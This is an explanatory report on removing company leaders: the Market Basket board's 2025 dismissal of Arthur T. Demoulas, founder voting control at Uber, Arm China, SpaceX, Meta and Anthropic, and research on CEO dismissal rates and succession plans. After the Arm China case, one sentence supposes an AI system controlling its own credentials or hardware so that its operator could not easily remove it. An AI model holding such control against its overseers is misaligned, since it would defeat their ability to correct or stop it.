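### Suspension and dismissal

The directors started preparing that month. Hachigian asked Stephen Bebis, a friend of one of the sisters, whether he would serve as interim chief executive if needed. He and Collins also asked a recently retired executive whether staff would walk out if anything happened to Demoulas, and the executive doubted it. Judging from the testimony Laster cites, this was the same lieutenant Demoulas had once asked about locking the doors.

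In April one sister's son, who ran the deli and seafood departments, told the directors that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing store managers to be ready to choose sides. The retired executive had heard the same. The directors then learned that Demoulas, without asking the board, had paid employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014.

They hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and three public relations firms. On 16 May they formed a committee of themselves, with all the board's powers, to keep their plans from the one remaining director close to Demoulas. On 28 May they suspended Demoulas with pay, along with his two chief lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law.

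Demoulas fought back through the press. His spokesperson's firm set up a website that published the directors' and sisters' contact details, and some of them received death threats. The two lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to rally employees, although the board had barred them from doing so. In August the spokesperson promoted a newspaper column that urged customers to boycott the stores.

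Quinn Emanuel interviewed the directors and 24 current and former employees. In its report of 2 September, the firm concluded that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout and boycott if the board dismissed him. The firm was not neutral, since it was already advising the directors and later represented them at trial. But Demoulas did refuse to condemn a boycott when the firm's investigators asked him to.

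Mediation by a former Delaware judge failed. On 9 September the three outsiders, by then the only directors left, voted unanimously to dismiss Demoulas without cause and sued to have a court confirm that the dismissal was valid.

### The Delaware ruling

Demoulas wanted his job back and asked for no compensation. By the time of the three-day trial in December 2025, nobody disputed that the board had followed the rules for a valid vote. But he argued that the directors had acted in bad faith by serving his sisters rather than the company.

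The burden of proof was decisive, and the business judgment rule placed it on Demoulas. If he had met it, he would have won, because the directors did not try to show that their actions were entirely fair. He focused his challenge on the suspension rather than the dismissal, arguing that everything he did afterwards was self-defence. Laster accepted that framing for the sake of argument and still ruled against him on 20 April 2026.

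Demoulas had some evidence that the directors favored his sisters. The sisters had chosen all three and talked to them often, and one sister thanked Hachigian by text for "going the distance with us". Hachigian had also edited the draft minutes to remove a remark in which Demoulas sounded open to other successors, and Laster called that edit questionable. But the three had joined the board over almost five years and had spent much of that time trying to work with Demoulas. When the most hostile sister wanted faster action, Hachigian told her to wait. The family quarrel also threatened the company, so Laster saw nothing wrong with the directors considering it.

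For other boards, the most useful part of the ruling concerns the rumours of a walkout. Hachigian admitted that he could not judge how credible the reports were and had not tried to verify them. One came from a nephew who, Demoulas said, wanted to advance his own career. Laster replied that the courtroom rule against hearsay does not apply in a boardroom, and that the directors could decide how much to find out before acting. They could weigh the rumours together with the 2014 walkout, the bonuses and Demoulas's behaviour at meetings, and they did not have to wait for the stores to close.

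Laster had to decide only whether the directors honestly and rationally feared a walkout, not whether one would have happened. Even a doubtful warning was worth taking seriously, because Market Basket takes in almost $8 billion a year and closing every store for six weeks would cost about $900 million in sales. But suspending a popular leader could itself have set off the walkout the directors feared, and the ruling gives them the same protection if they misjudged that risk.

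Demoulas also complained that the directors had ambushed his allies on the board. Laster found no deception, because a regular board meeting needs no agenda and directors may keep quiet about what they plan to raise. A court can still undo a vote if a false statement lured a colleague to the meeting, or if the notice of a special meeting left out the main business. Laster also found the committee lawful, because the directors had a rational fear of leaks. He warned that a committee might be unlawful if it did the board's work for a long time and shut out a director.

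On 2 June 2026 Demoulas announced that he would not appeal. In the statement, which InsideLowell's *Demoulas Will Not Appeal Court Ruling* prints in full, his spokesperson called the removal a coup and argued that the court had decided only the "narrow issue" of the board's authority. That understates the ruling, since the trial was about the directors' motives. But she was right that the court did not decide whether the dismissal was wise, and Laster wrote that "only time will tell".

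### Why the second dismissal held

| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares behind the dismissal | 50.5% (rival branch) | About 60% (three sisters) |
| Shares on Demoulas's side | 49.5%, counting his sisters | About 28% |
| Preparation | New board majority acted within the month | Majority in place for 19 months before the suspension |
| Demoulas's lieutenants | In a position to call on store managers | Suspended with him |
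| Staff reaction | Six-week walkout | No walkout |
| Trading | Hundreds of millions of dollars in lost revenue | "Performing well", according to Laster |

Holders of a majority of the shares supported both dismissals, so votes alone cannot explain the different results. A buyout was more likely in 2014, when Demoulas and his sisters already owned nearly half the company and the owners of the other half were willing to sell. By 2025 his sisters opposed him. Hachigian had estimated in 2024 that buying out one family would cost $1.2 billion, which implies about $3.6 billion for all three sisters, and the board said repeatedly that the company was not for sale. Even if a walkout had damaged the company, there would have been no obvious deal to end it.

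That helps to explain why Demoulas did not get the company back, but it does not explain why employees kept working. Suspending the lieutenants probably helped, perhaps mainly because they could no longer give orders to store managers. It did not silence them, since they spent the summer touring the stores. The directors' preparations and the suspensions happened at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Employees may also have been less willing to walk out over a quarrel between Demoulas and the sisters who had helped him buy the company.

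The interim leader is a less likely explanation for the lack of a walkout that summer, because Donald Mulligan, the chief financial officer for 27 years, took over only on 16 September. Until then a group of executives ran the company. The Boston Globe's *What's happening inside Market Basket?*, published about two weeks after the suspension, quotes Hachigian as saying that the group was mostly the same senior managers as before. Keeping those managers may have reassured staff more than any single appointment.

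The directors also removed Demoulas in stages, as Apple's had removed Jobs. Employees saw the stores run without him for 15 weeks before the board dismissed him, and during his suspension they could still hope that he would return. This too could have kept them at work, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other circumstances.

The comparison suggests that Market Basket's troubles in 2014 did not arise simply because it could not function without Demoulas. By the directors' own account, he was as able an operator in 2025 as before, yet the stores stayed open without him. In 2014, the resistance to his removal endangered the company more than his absence did. After he won that year, employees knew that a walkout could succeed, but the next board also knew to prepare for one.

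### The company since the dismissal

Market Basket is privately owned, so it has no share price to show how investors judge the change. Two weeks after the suspension, Hachigian said weekly store sales were higher than a year earlier. Laster found that the company was performing well but gave no figures to support this. NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* reported that prices had been rising, perhaps because of the new leadership, inflation or tariffs. Higher prices can raise sales even when customers buy no more, so sales are an uncertain guide to the company's performance.

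Market Basket was due to open a new store in Scarborough, Maine, on 6 November 2026, according to *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (Dionne, 2026). The opening is weak evidence in the new management's favour, because the company bought a site there under Demoulas. The purchase was one of the directors' grievances, because they heard of it only minutes before the public did in November 2024.

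Ten days after the ruling, Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president* (2026) reported that Chuck Casassa, who had started as a teenage bagger in 1976, would become president. Mulligan would retire but stay on as an adviser. By then, more than seven months had passed since the directors dismissed Demoulas, whom they had criticised for resisting a succession plan, and they had still not named a permanent chief executive.

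Demoulas remains a large shareholder and says he will keep trying "to set right what has gone so wrong here". His shares and one sister's would come to just under 49%, so to regain control he would need the votes of two sisters, or of one sister and part of the trust. Laster found that the three sisters did not always agree, and Demoulas lost his job in 2014 because a single relative changed sides.

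## Leaders who control the votes or the company seal

Leaders who control the votes or the company seal can resist dismissal even if no employee or investor takes their side. Arthur T. Demoulas could not stop his second dismissal from Market Basket because his sisters had more votes than he did. If each of his shares had carried ten votes and everyone else's one, his 28% stake would have given him about 80% of the votes, enough to replace the directors. Many technology founders have shares with extra votes like these. At Arm China, a chief executive without the votes kept control for almost two years because he had the company seal, the stamp that authenticated its documents.

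### Shares with extra votes

A company can issue classes of shares that carry different numbers of votes. Founders and other insiders typically get ten or even twenty votes a share, while ordinary investors get one, according to a Fortune (2026) report on SpaceX's plans to sell shares to the public.

Suppose a company has 110 shares. The founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns 100, with one vote each. Each side has 100 votes, so the founder holds half the votes with 10/110, or about 9.1%, of the shares. In general, if the founder's shares carry v votes each, the founder needs 1/(v + 1) of all shares to hold half the votes. At twenty votes a share, that is about 4.8%.

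A founder can therefore sell most of their stake without losing control. A founder who owns 40% of a company in ten-vote shares has 87% of the votes if all other shares carry one vote. If the founder sells three-quarters of that stake to the public as one-vote shares, they still have 53% of the votes.

Such structures used to be much rarer. The finance professor Jay Ritter found more than one class of shares at 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

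### Uber, 2017

Travis Kalanick, the chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, had only about 16% of the votes in 2017. The venture capital firm Benchmark had about 20%, according to its *Verified Complaint* (2017), which accused him of fraud. But Uber's large shareholders had signed a voting agreement that set who could fill each board seat, so even investors with a majority of the votes could not simply elect new directors.

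In June 2016 the shareholders had enlarged the board from eight voting directors to eleven and let Kalanick name the three new ones. Holders of most of the Class B shares chose four other directors, and Benchmark alleged that Kalanick and his allies controlled that class. If so, they could fill seven of the eleven seats, in addition to the one reserved for the chief executive. The three new seats were still empty a year later, so Kalanick could probably have responded to a hostile board by filling them.

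The investors instead demanded Kalanick's resignation in a letter. Fortune (2017) reported that Bill Gurley, a Benchmark partner, persuaded four other major shareholders to endorse it. The letter's backers together held about 40% of the votes. They sent it on 20 June 2017, and Kalanick resigned that evening.

Their leverage came from what they could do outside the boardroom. Benchmark said it held back a fraud suit and a public campaign with other large shareholders to remove Kalanick, in return for written commitments from him. He was in a poor position to face either. Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, was suing Uber over stolen trade secrets, and The New York Times had revealed that Uber used a tool called Greyball to deceive officials in places that had banned its service. A week before the letter, Uber had published the recommendations of an outside investigation into its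 workplace culture, the first of which was to "review and reallocate" Kalanick's responsibilities. This is Benchmark's account of the bargain, and Kalanick may have had other reasons to give in, including a recent family tragedy.

The investors got Kalanick to resign, but he kept his shares and his right to name directors. About two days later he gave up the chief executive's board seat and appointed himself to one of the three seats he controlled. He also sat on the committee looking for his successor, according to eWeek's *VC Firm Benchmark Capital Sues to Oust Kalanick From Uber’s Board*. In his resignation letter he had promised that the other two new directors would be independent and would need approval from nearly all the existing directors. When he received an amendment to the voting agreement that would have made these promises binding, he replied that he was "not ready to sign".

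Benchmark sued on 10 August to have the three seats cancelled, saying that Kalanick was preparing to return as chief executive. He called the suit a fabrication and argued that the dispute belonged in arbitration. According to Fortune (2017), his lawyers added that Benchmark's $12 million investment had grown to more than $7 billion under him. According to another Fortune report (2017), some other investors opposed Benchmark and tried to persuade it to leave the board and sell much of its stake.

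Benchmark had given up its best threats in exchange for a promise. It would have been safer had it insisted that Kalanick sign the amendment along with his resignation, while he still feared the lawsuit.

### Arm China, 2020 to 2022

Arm China is the Chinese joint venture of Arm, a British chip designer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In 2020 the venture's board voted to dismiss its chairman and chief executive, Allen Wu, and Arm announced new management. But Wu remained in control, as EqualOcean's *Arm Regains Control of China Joint Venture* describes. He still had the company seal, and the government's register still listed him as the company's legal representative.

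A Chinese company's seal, or chop, is the stamp that authenticates its official documents. A stamped contract normally binds the company, as an authorised signature would elsewhere. The legal representative is the person registered with the authorities as entitled to act in the company's name. Banks and customers look at the stamp and the register, and they can't easily find out what happened at a board meeting. As long as Wu had the seal and the registration, they had good reason to treat his instructions as the company's. An application to register a new legal representative normally needs the company's stamp too, so whoever has the seal can obstruct the change.

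Wu refused to hand over the seal or the company's registration documents, according to *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* (Tom's Hardware). *ARM moves to regain control in China, clear path to IPO* (eeNews Analog) adds that he reportedly hired guards to keep Arm's executives and the venture's directors off the premises. Arm could not audit the business, which complicated SoftBank's plan to take Arm public.

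The deadlock ended on 28 April 2022, when Arm China registered a new legal representative, Liu Renchen, with the market regulator in Shenzhen. Liu was a deputy dean at a Tsinghua University research institute in Shenzhen and a member of the city's political advisory committee. Che, a South China Morning Post reporter, wrote that SoftBank had won with the Chinese government's apparent help. According to Li (2022), Liu's co-chief executive, Eric Chen, had led SoftBank's negotiations with the government.

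The next day, the venture's majority shareholders announced in a statement published by Arm (2022) that the venture's board had unanimously appointed both men. An Arm spokesperson told Goh and Lee (2022) that the Shenzhen authorities had also issued Liu a new seal and business licence. PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO* identifies this as the main difference from the first dismissal, after which Wu could still act for the company.

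Wu did not accept the change and, in an email quoted in Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm’s China JV Rages On*, denied that the board had ever met on the matter. The company's official WeChat account published a letter backing him as leader, said to be signed by more than 430 employees. The letter is weak evidence of what employees thought, because Arm China said in May that Wu still controlled its social media accounts. Wu also still had the old seal, but it was much less useful once the authorities had recognised Liu and given him a new one.

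The directors had the majority owners' support but still needed a government agency to make their decision effective. A company in another country could face a milder version of this problem if only its chief executive had access to the bank accounts. So could the operator of an AI system that controlled its own credentials or hardware.

### SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic

Votes and board seats are divided quite differently at three large companies that develop AI.

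| Company | Who could dismiss the chief executive | Who could replace those people |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk himself, through his ten-vote shares | Nobody, while he holds most of those shares |
| Meta | The board | Mark Zuckerberg, through his extra votes |
| Anthropic | The board, where a trust fills four of the seven seats | The trust for four directors, the founders for three |

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, published its plans for a stock market listing in May 2026. Musk has 85% of the votes, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). Only holders of the ten-vote Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds most of those shares. Class B shares sold by other insiders become ordinary one-vote shares unless Musk buys them, so these sales can increase his voting power.

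At Meta, the owner of Facebook, Zuckerberg can choose the directors, but they can still vote to dismiss him. He would then have to replace them to get his job back, as Klaassen set out to do at Allegro. The board would be unlikely to win, but it could at least force the founder to overrule it openly. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss their founder. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost's *Letter to SpaceX*, from officials who oversee public pension funds in New York and California, objected that this arrangement was more restrictive than those at Meta, Alphabet or Snap.

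A controlling vote does not protect a founder from every kind of pressure. WeWork's founder had one in 2019 but still gave up his job.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and went public on 19 November 2026, divides power between its founders and a trust. Seven founders jointly own a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. Wise (2026) explained in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how to use it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, are two of the seven. If she sided with him, his opponents would need four of the other five. If no four founders agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

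The Class F share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes regardless of how much of the company they own, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Figures in Lichtenberg's report imply that the founders together own about 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2%. If they relied on shares with ten votes each instead, those donations would reduce their votes from 53% to 17%. The Class F share lapses if the group has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

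The founders cannot, however, use the Class F share to choose most of the directors. That power belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four directors appointed by the trust could dismiss Amodei, and the founders could not use the share's votes to replace them. SpaceX and Meta lack this check. The trustees are not Anthropic directors, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

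The trust can use this power only if it fills its seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* in early October that one of the four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The chief executive can normally break ties unless he has a conflict of interest, which he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal. Even without his casting vote, a three-to-three split would leave him in office.

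It is also hard to know what the trustees would do in a crisis. They choose their own successors, but Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the trust described its members as experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be good at judging whether a chief executive is honest with the board, but they may need outside help to judge a dispute over the safety of an AI model.

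In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders may also be able to overrule the trust if employees join them. Trustees who backed Amodei's dismissal against the wishes of the staff could then face a coalition much like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but with shareholder votes as well as a threat to resign.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once the Class F share lapses, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. Staggered terms would protect the board from a sudden takeover but make it harder for shareholders to replace directors who refused to dismiss a poor chief executive.

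### Arguments over founder control

The usual argument for extra votes is that they let founders pursue plans that take years to become profitable. A chief executive who could lose the job after two bad quarters has less reason to start such a project. Similarly, in the models that Adams and colleagues surveyed, a board's threat of dismissal can discourage effort. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has another reason for extra votes, since its founders may want to give up profits for safety when ordinary shareholders would not.

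Critics object that founders can make decisions whose costs fall mostly on other people. Suppose a founder has half the votes and 9.1% of the shares, and favours an acquisition that would lose the company $1 billion but bring the founder $200 million through another business. The founder would lose about $91 million as a shareholder but gain $109 million overall. The other shareholders would lose $909 million and could not outvote the founder. The pension officials similarly argued that SpaceX's public investors would bear most of the financial risk without a matching say in who runs the company.

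A founder who deserves that trust today may also lose the ability or motives that earned it. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) in a discussion of OpenAI that a governance arrangement has to work for the long term, and that people should "imagine successors who are not as congenial". His advice applies equally to founders who stay for decades. Anthropic's plan covers the founders' departure but would not help if four of them stayed and became worse at the job.

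Ritter's data are some evidence that extra votes for founders don't usually ruin a company soon after it lists. Among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points.

Ritter's comparison is weaker evidence that founder control makes companies more valuable. Investors accept weak voting rights more readily at a company they badly want to own, so the most promising companies may be the ones whose founders can demand extra votes. If investors also pay less for shares with little voting power, their later returns start from a lower price and could look good even if the company would have done better under a stronger board. The comparison also covers only three years, whereas Anthropic's founders could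 keep their controlling vote for the rest of their careers.

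## How often boards dismiss, and whether a ready successor matters

Most chief executives have no controlling vote, and many boards dismiss theirs without a fight. The dismissals of Altman in 2023 and Demoulas in 2014 became famous because they met so much resistance, so such cases can make failed dismissals seem more common than they are.

Outsiders cannot easily distinguish a board that keeps a poor chief executive because it fears a walkout from one that is satisfied with its chief executive. Missing the cases where a board did not dare to dismiss makes boards seem more powerful than they are. Some dismissals also happen quietly, and missing those has the opposite effect.

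Large samples at least include the dismissals that the public doesn't remember, which are the great majority. *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?* (Celentano and Mello, 2024) covers large American listed companies from 1998 to 2018. It counts 4,219 changes of chief executive in 36,387 company-years, and 1,050 of those changes were dismissals. In an average year, about 12% of companies changed their chief executive and 3% dismissed one, which amounts to 50 dismissals.

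These data don't reliably show when boards reverse a dismissal, though. For example, *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) records a departure when a standard database of executives shows a new chief executive. If a board removes a leader and reinstates the same person twelve days later, the database may never show a change.

### Telling a dismissal from a retirement

Companies don't have to reveal why a chief executive left, and both sides usually prefer the departure to look voluntary. Researchers therefore use rules to classify departures as forced or voluntary. *Changing of the Guards* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Hwang, 2018) describes a typical set. A departure counts as forced if the press reports that the executive was fired or left under pressure. It also counts if the executive was under 60 and the press does not mention death, poor health or another job, or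 if the company announced a retirement less than six months ahead.

Such rules would count a 55-year-old who simply wanted a rest as dismissed, and a 64-year-old whom the board had pushed into a well-planned retirement as having left voluntarily. Jenter and Lewellen cite a study of private board minutes that found dismissals nobody could have identified from public information.

Some cases are hard to classify even with good press coverage. When Shantanu Narayen announced in March 2026 that he would step down after many years leading the software company Adobe, Fortune (2026) attributed his departure at least partly to investors' impatience with the company's progress in AI. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to count it as a departure under pressure or a retirement.

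Estimates of the forced share of departures vary accordingly. Most of the earlier studies that Jenter and Lewellen list put it between 13% and 21%. Celentano and Mello's counts imply 25%, and the share in Cvijanović's sample is nearly 28%. Some of the variation comes from different years and companies, but any single dismissal rate is best treated as approximate.

### What a low dismissal rate implies

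Boards might dismiss only 2% or 3% of chief executives a year because most of them are good. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) built a model to provide a benchmark. It used newspaper reports to identify dismissals among chief executives who left large American companies between 1970 and 2006, and found a rate of about 2% a year.

In Taylor's model, the board cannot observe the chief executive's ability directly. Each year it revises its opinion based on the company's profits and other signs, such as changes in market share. It dismisses the chief executive if the expected gain from an untried replacement exceeds the cost of the dismissal. Taylor worked out how large that cost would have to be for boards in the model to dismiss chief executives as rarely as real boards do.

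The answer was about $1.3 billion, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. Only $300 million of that was a real cost to the company, including severance, search fees and disruption. Taylor attributed the other $1 billion to entrenchment, meaning burdens that fall on directors but not shareholders, such as the stress of a dismissal or the loss of a friend. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, this would be the board's margin of leniency.

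Suppose replacing the chief executive would make a company worth $800 million more, before subtracting the real dismissal cost of $300 million. Shareholders would gain $500 million, but a board that acts as if dismissal costs $1.3 billion would keep the incumbent.

Taylor estimated that without entrenchment, boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year and the value of S&P 500 companies would rise by a one-time 3%. The gain is modest because boards already dismiss the worst leaders, so the extra dismissals would remove people who were, in his words, "bad but not horrible".

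These figures are uncertain. In his summary, Taylor gave a more cautious total perceived cost of "at least $200 million". He also found less entrenchment after 1990 than before, and almost none in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because directors there care more about their public reputations. The $1 billion average is therefore a poor guide to a company like Nvidia.

Celentano and Mello estimated a similar model on their later sample. In it, boards act as if a dismissal costs 8.7% of the company's assets, or $187 million for the median company. Of that, 2.6% of assets is the real cost to shareholders and 6.1% is the directors' personal cost. In both studies, the directors' own reluctance accounts for at least 70% of the perceived cost, but the studies share so many assumptions that their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

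Bloxham (2011) doubted that boards take the immediate costs of a dismissal very seriously, and pointed out that Google's board had given its outgoing chief executive, Eric Schmidt, $100 million in shares and options. A more serious problem is that Celentano and Mello infer the real cost of dismissal from profits at companies that dismissed their chief executives, so a board that held back because it expected an exodus contributes nothing to the estimate. In the model, its caution counts as personal reluctance, even though the exodus would have cost shareholders money. Taylor's split probably has the same flaw, since some of what he calls entrenchment may be a sensible fear of a walkout like the one at Market Basket in 2014.

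Taylor adds that shareholders might knowingly accept some entrenchment, for instance by appointing a friendly board to attract a talented executive. His model begins after that choice, so it cannot be used to determine whether shareholders would be better off with stricter directors from the start.

### Departures that poor results cause

Jenter and Lewellen estimate how many chief executives leave because of performance without classifying each departure as forced or voluntary. They use the departure rate at companies with excellent results as a baseline, since some chief executives retire, fall ill or move on even when results are excellent. If departures are more common at companies with worse results, they attribute the additional ones to performance, regardless of who made the decision.

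They applied this idea to 2,727 departures in 23,399 years of chief executives' service at American companies between 1993 and 2011. They ranked companies by share returns relative to their industry. In the top tenth, 7.7% of chief executives left each year, and in the bottom tenth 18.7% did. The simplest estimate of the departures that poor results caused in the bottom tenth is

(18.7% − 7.7%) / (100% − 7.7%) ≈ 12%.

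The division allows for executives who would have left that year anyway. By this method, an estimated 4.4% of chief executives across all companies leave each year because of poor performance, accounting for 38% of departures. The method assumes that nobody in the top tenth left because of poor results. A second method drops that assumption and gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures.

Many departures usually classified as voluntary must therefore be responses to poor results. The yearly rate of these "voluntary" departures roughly doubles, from 6.8% at the best-performing companies to 13.7% at the worst. If many of the extra departures were really dismissals, boards are stricter than Taylor's 2% implies, and his estimate of entrenchment is too high. But some of these executives may have chosen to quit, and the method leaves out leaders dismissed over scandals at successful companies.

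The results also cast doubt on the idea that leaders become much safer the longer they stay. Under the usual rules for classifying departures, the yearly dismissal rate falls from 4.6% in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% after the sixteenth, but the rate of departures caused by poor performance falls only from 7.0% to 5.3%. Long-serving leaders tend to be old, and the rules treat most departures at that age as retirements. Much of the apparent fall in dismissals therefore comes from how researchers classify departures, though Hermalin and Weisbach may be right that success weakens supervision.

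Some boards also seem to dismiss leaders for results beyond their control. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, examined 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 and classified 875 as forced. A fall in an industry's performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of a dismissal. A board judging only the chief executive would first subtract the industry's results. The finding is sensitive to how researchers classify departures and measure performance.

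A more charitable explanation is that a slump may call for different skills, so the leader who suited the boom is no longer the best choice. Another is that staff may resist a dismissal less in a slump, because they have fewer jobs to go to and their threats to leave are less believable. But a higher dismissal rate doesn't always mean better boards. Fisman et al., in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, found that shielding directors from shareholder pressure can improve their decisions about whom to dismiss.

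### Turnover in 2025 and 2026

The most recent counts include departures of every kind, so they cannot show whether boards have become stricter. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 CEO Turnover Report* gives 2,032 departures at American companies in 2025, down 9% from 2024, although the number at listed companies was a record. The firm's *June CEO exits ease to 138* (2026) gives 920 departures in the first half of 2026, down from 1,235 a year earlier.

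*Companies are cycling through CEOs* (Umoh, 2026) reports that the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart counted 168 new chief executives at S&P 1500 companies in 2025, the most since 2010. That is about 11% of the companies, close to the long-run average. If the usual 3% dismissal rate still applied, about 45 of the 1,500 companies dismissed their leader.

Boards may be turning to more experienced replacements. Most of the chief executives they appointed in 2025 had never run a company. But in the first quarter of 2026, 41% of new chief executives in the S&P 500 had already led a listed company, up from 25% a year earlier, according to *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley, Sanderson and Combe, 2026). An experienced outsider may be able to take over quickly, but the board must first find and hire one.

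### What counts as a ready successor

Successor readiness means having a named person who could take over at once. Many companies that report a succession plan have only a procedure for choosing someone, with steps such as defining the skills the company needs and assessing its managers. *CEO Succession Roulette* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li, 2022) examined companies' filings and found that published plans never name candidates.

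An emergency interim is a person who has agreed to run the company while the board searches. Having one prevents a vacancy, but staff and investors still don't know who will lead the company in a year. The interim's commitment also matters, as OpenAI's directors learned with Murati. Companies appointed an interim in about a fifth of the departures that Cvijanović and colleagues studied.

A tested deputy has run a large part of the business, and the directors have seen the results. Sculley was better prepared than almost any deputy could be, because he was already Apple's chief executive when the board removed Jobs from the Macintosh division.

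Even a very large company can lack a ready successor. When Ken Lewis announced in September 2009 that he would retire from Bank of America by the end of the year, the board had no one ready to replace him. Several candidates turned down the job, and the board missed its deadlines. It named Brian Moynihan only days before Lewis left, as Cvijanović, Gantchev and Hwang recount.

Surveys suggest that formal succession plans have become much more common than ready successors. In a 2010 survey by the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford University, about half of respondents could not name a successor to their current chief executive, and 39% had no viable candidate inside the company. The average board spent two hours a year on succession, according to Cvijanović and colleagues. By 2019, about 70% of companies in another survey had a written plan. Yet Celentano and Mello cite a 2022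 survey which found that when a chief executive stepped down, the board could not name a successor in a third of cases. The surveys asked different people different questions, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

### Succession plans and dismissal

A succession plan could make dismissals more or less common. Directors with a replacement in mind have less to fear from a vacancy, so they might dismiss a chief executive more readily. But a board that regularly reviews its leader might correct problems early or arrange a dignified retirement, and so need to dismiss fewer people.

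Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li studied 3,280 chief executive departures between 1994 and 2010, comparing companies that had published a succession plan at least a year beforehand with those that had not. Departures at companies with plans were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be forced, against an average probability of about 28%. Companies with plans were also 7.1 points less likely to need an interim chief executive.

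One reason for caution is that the study counted a plan only if the company also referred to it when describing the departure. A company that has just fired its chief executive in a hurry is less likely to mention a plan, so the definition may favour orderly retirements. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 2018 version of the study did not have this requirement and still found a gap of 8 to 9 points.

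Celentano and Mello, by contrast, report that dismissals are more frequent while a succession plan is in place. Both findings could be true, because the first concerns the share of departures that are forced and theirs concerns the number of dismissals per year. Suppose 150 chief executives leave in a year at 1,000 companies with plans, 33 of them dismissed, and 100 leave at 1,000 companies without plans, 28 of them dismissed. The companies with plans dismiss more chief executives, but only 22% of their departures are forced, compared with 28% at the companies without plans.

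Any difference in how often companies with and without a succession plan dismiss their chief executives is probably small. Celentano and Mello identify the successor after 304 dismissals at companies with a plan, which is 29% of all dismissals in their sample. Companies with plans account for 34% of the company-years. Unless the count leaves out many dismissals at these companies, dismissals were no more common with a plan than without one.

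Succession plans seem to affect when boards dismiss a chief executive more clearly than how often they do so. Celentano and Mello compared each company's profits, as a percentage of its assets, with the average for its industry. Around a dismissal, companies with a plan fell to about 2 points below their industry, and companies without one to about 5 points below. From the year before the dismissal to the year itself, the drop was 1.7 points with a plan and 2.6 without. The gap had opened before the dismissal, which suggests that boards with plans acted sooner. Companies that promoted an insider under a plan did best, though the comparison with outsiders rests on too few cases to be reliable.

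Naveen (2006) used a simpler sign of a likely successor, the presence of a president or chief operating officer younger than the chief executive. When Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li added her measure to their analysis, it predicted that the next chief executive would last longer, but not whether a departure was forced or whether the company needed an interim chief executive. However, many people hold these titles without the board ever having considered them for the top job.

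### Do plans strengthen boards, or do strong boards plan?

Boards willing to stand up to a chief executive may be more likely both to plan for a successor and to dismiss for poor results. In that case, the plan might have little effect on dismissals. Companies with plans tend to have more independent directors, and chief executives who own less of the company and have served for less time. These companies are also larger, with more than twice the assets of companies without plans in Celentano and Mello's sample.

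Researchers have tried several ways to separate the effect of a succession plan from the effect of the board itself. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li matched companies with plans to similar companies without them, but they could not match on characteristics they couldn't measure, such as a director's willingness to confront a colleague.

The 2018 version used the share of a company's twenty closest competitors that had published plans to predict whether the company would have one. If competitors' plans affect a company's dismissals only by encouraging it to adopt a plan, any link between this prediction and dismissals must come from the company's own plan. Plans were again associated with a lower share of forced departures. But close competitors often have the same investors and face the same market conditions, which could affect dismissals directly, and Cvijanović and colleagues accept that the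 test cannot settle whether plans cause the difference.

Cvijanović and colleagues also examined what happened after December 2006, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, made companies publish more about how they measured executives' performance. Dismissals then followed performance more closely at companies without succession plans. At companies with plans, dismissals already followed performance closely, and the rule made little difference. They conclude that boards with plans were readier to replace a poor leader. But the rule improved companies' measures of performance without giving them successors, so the boards with plans may simply have been measuring performance better all along.

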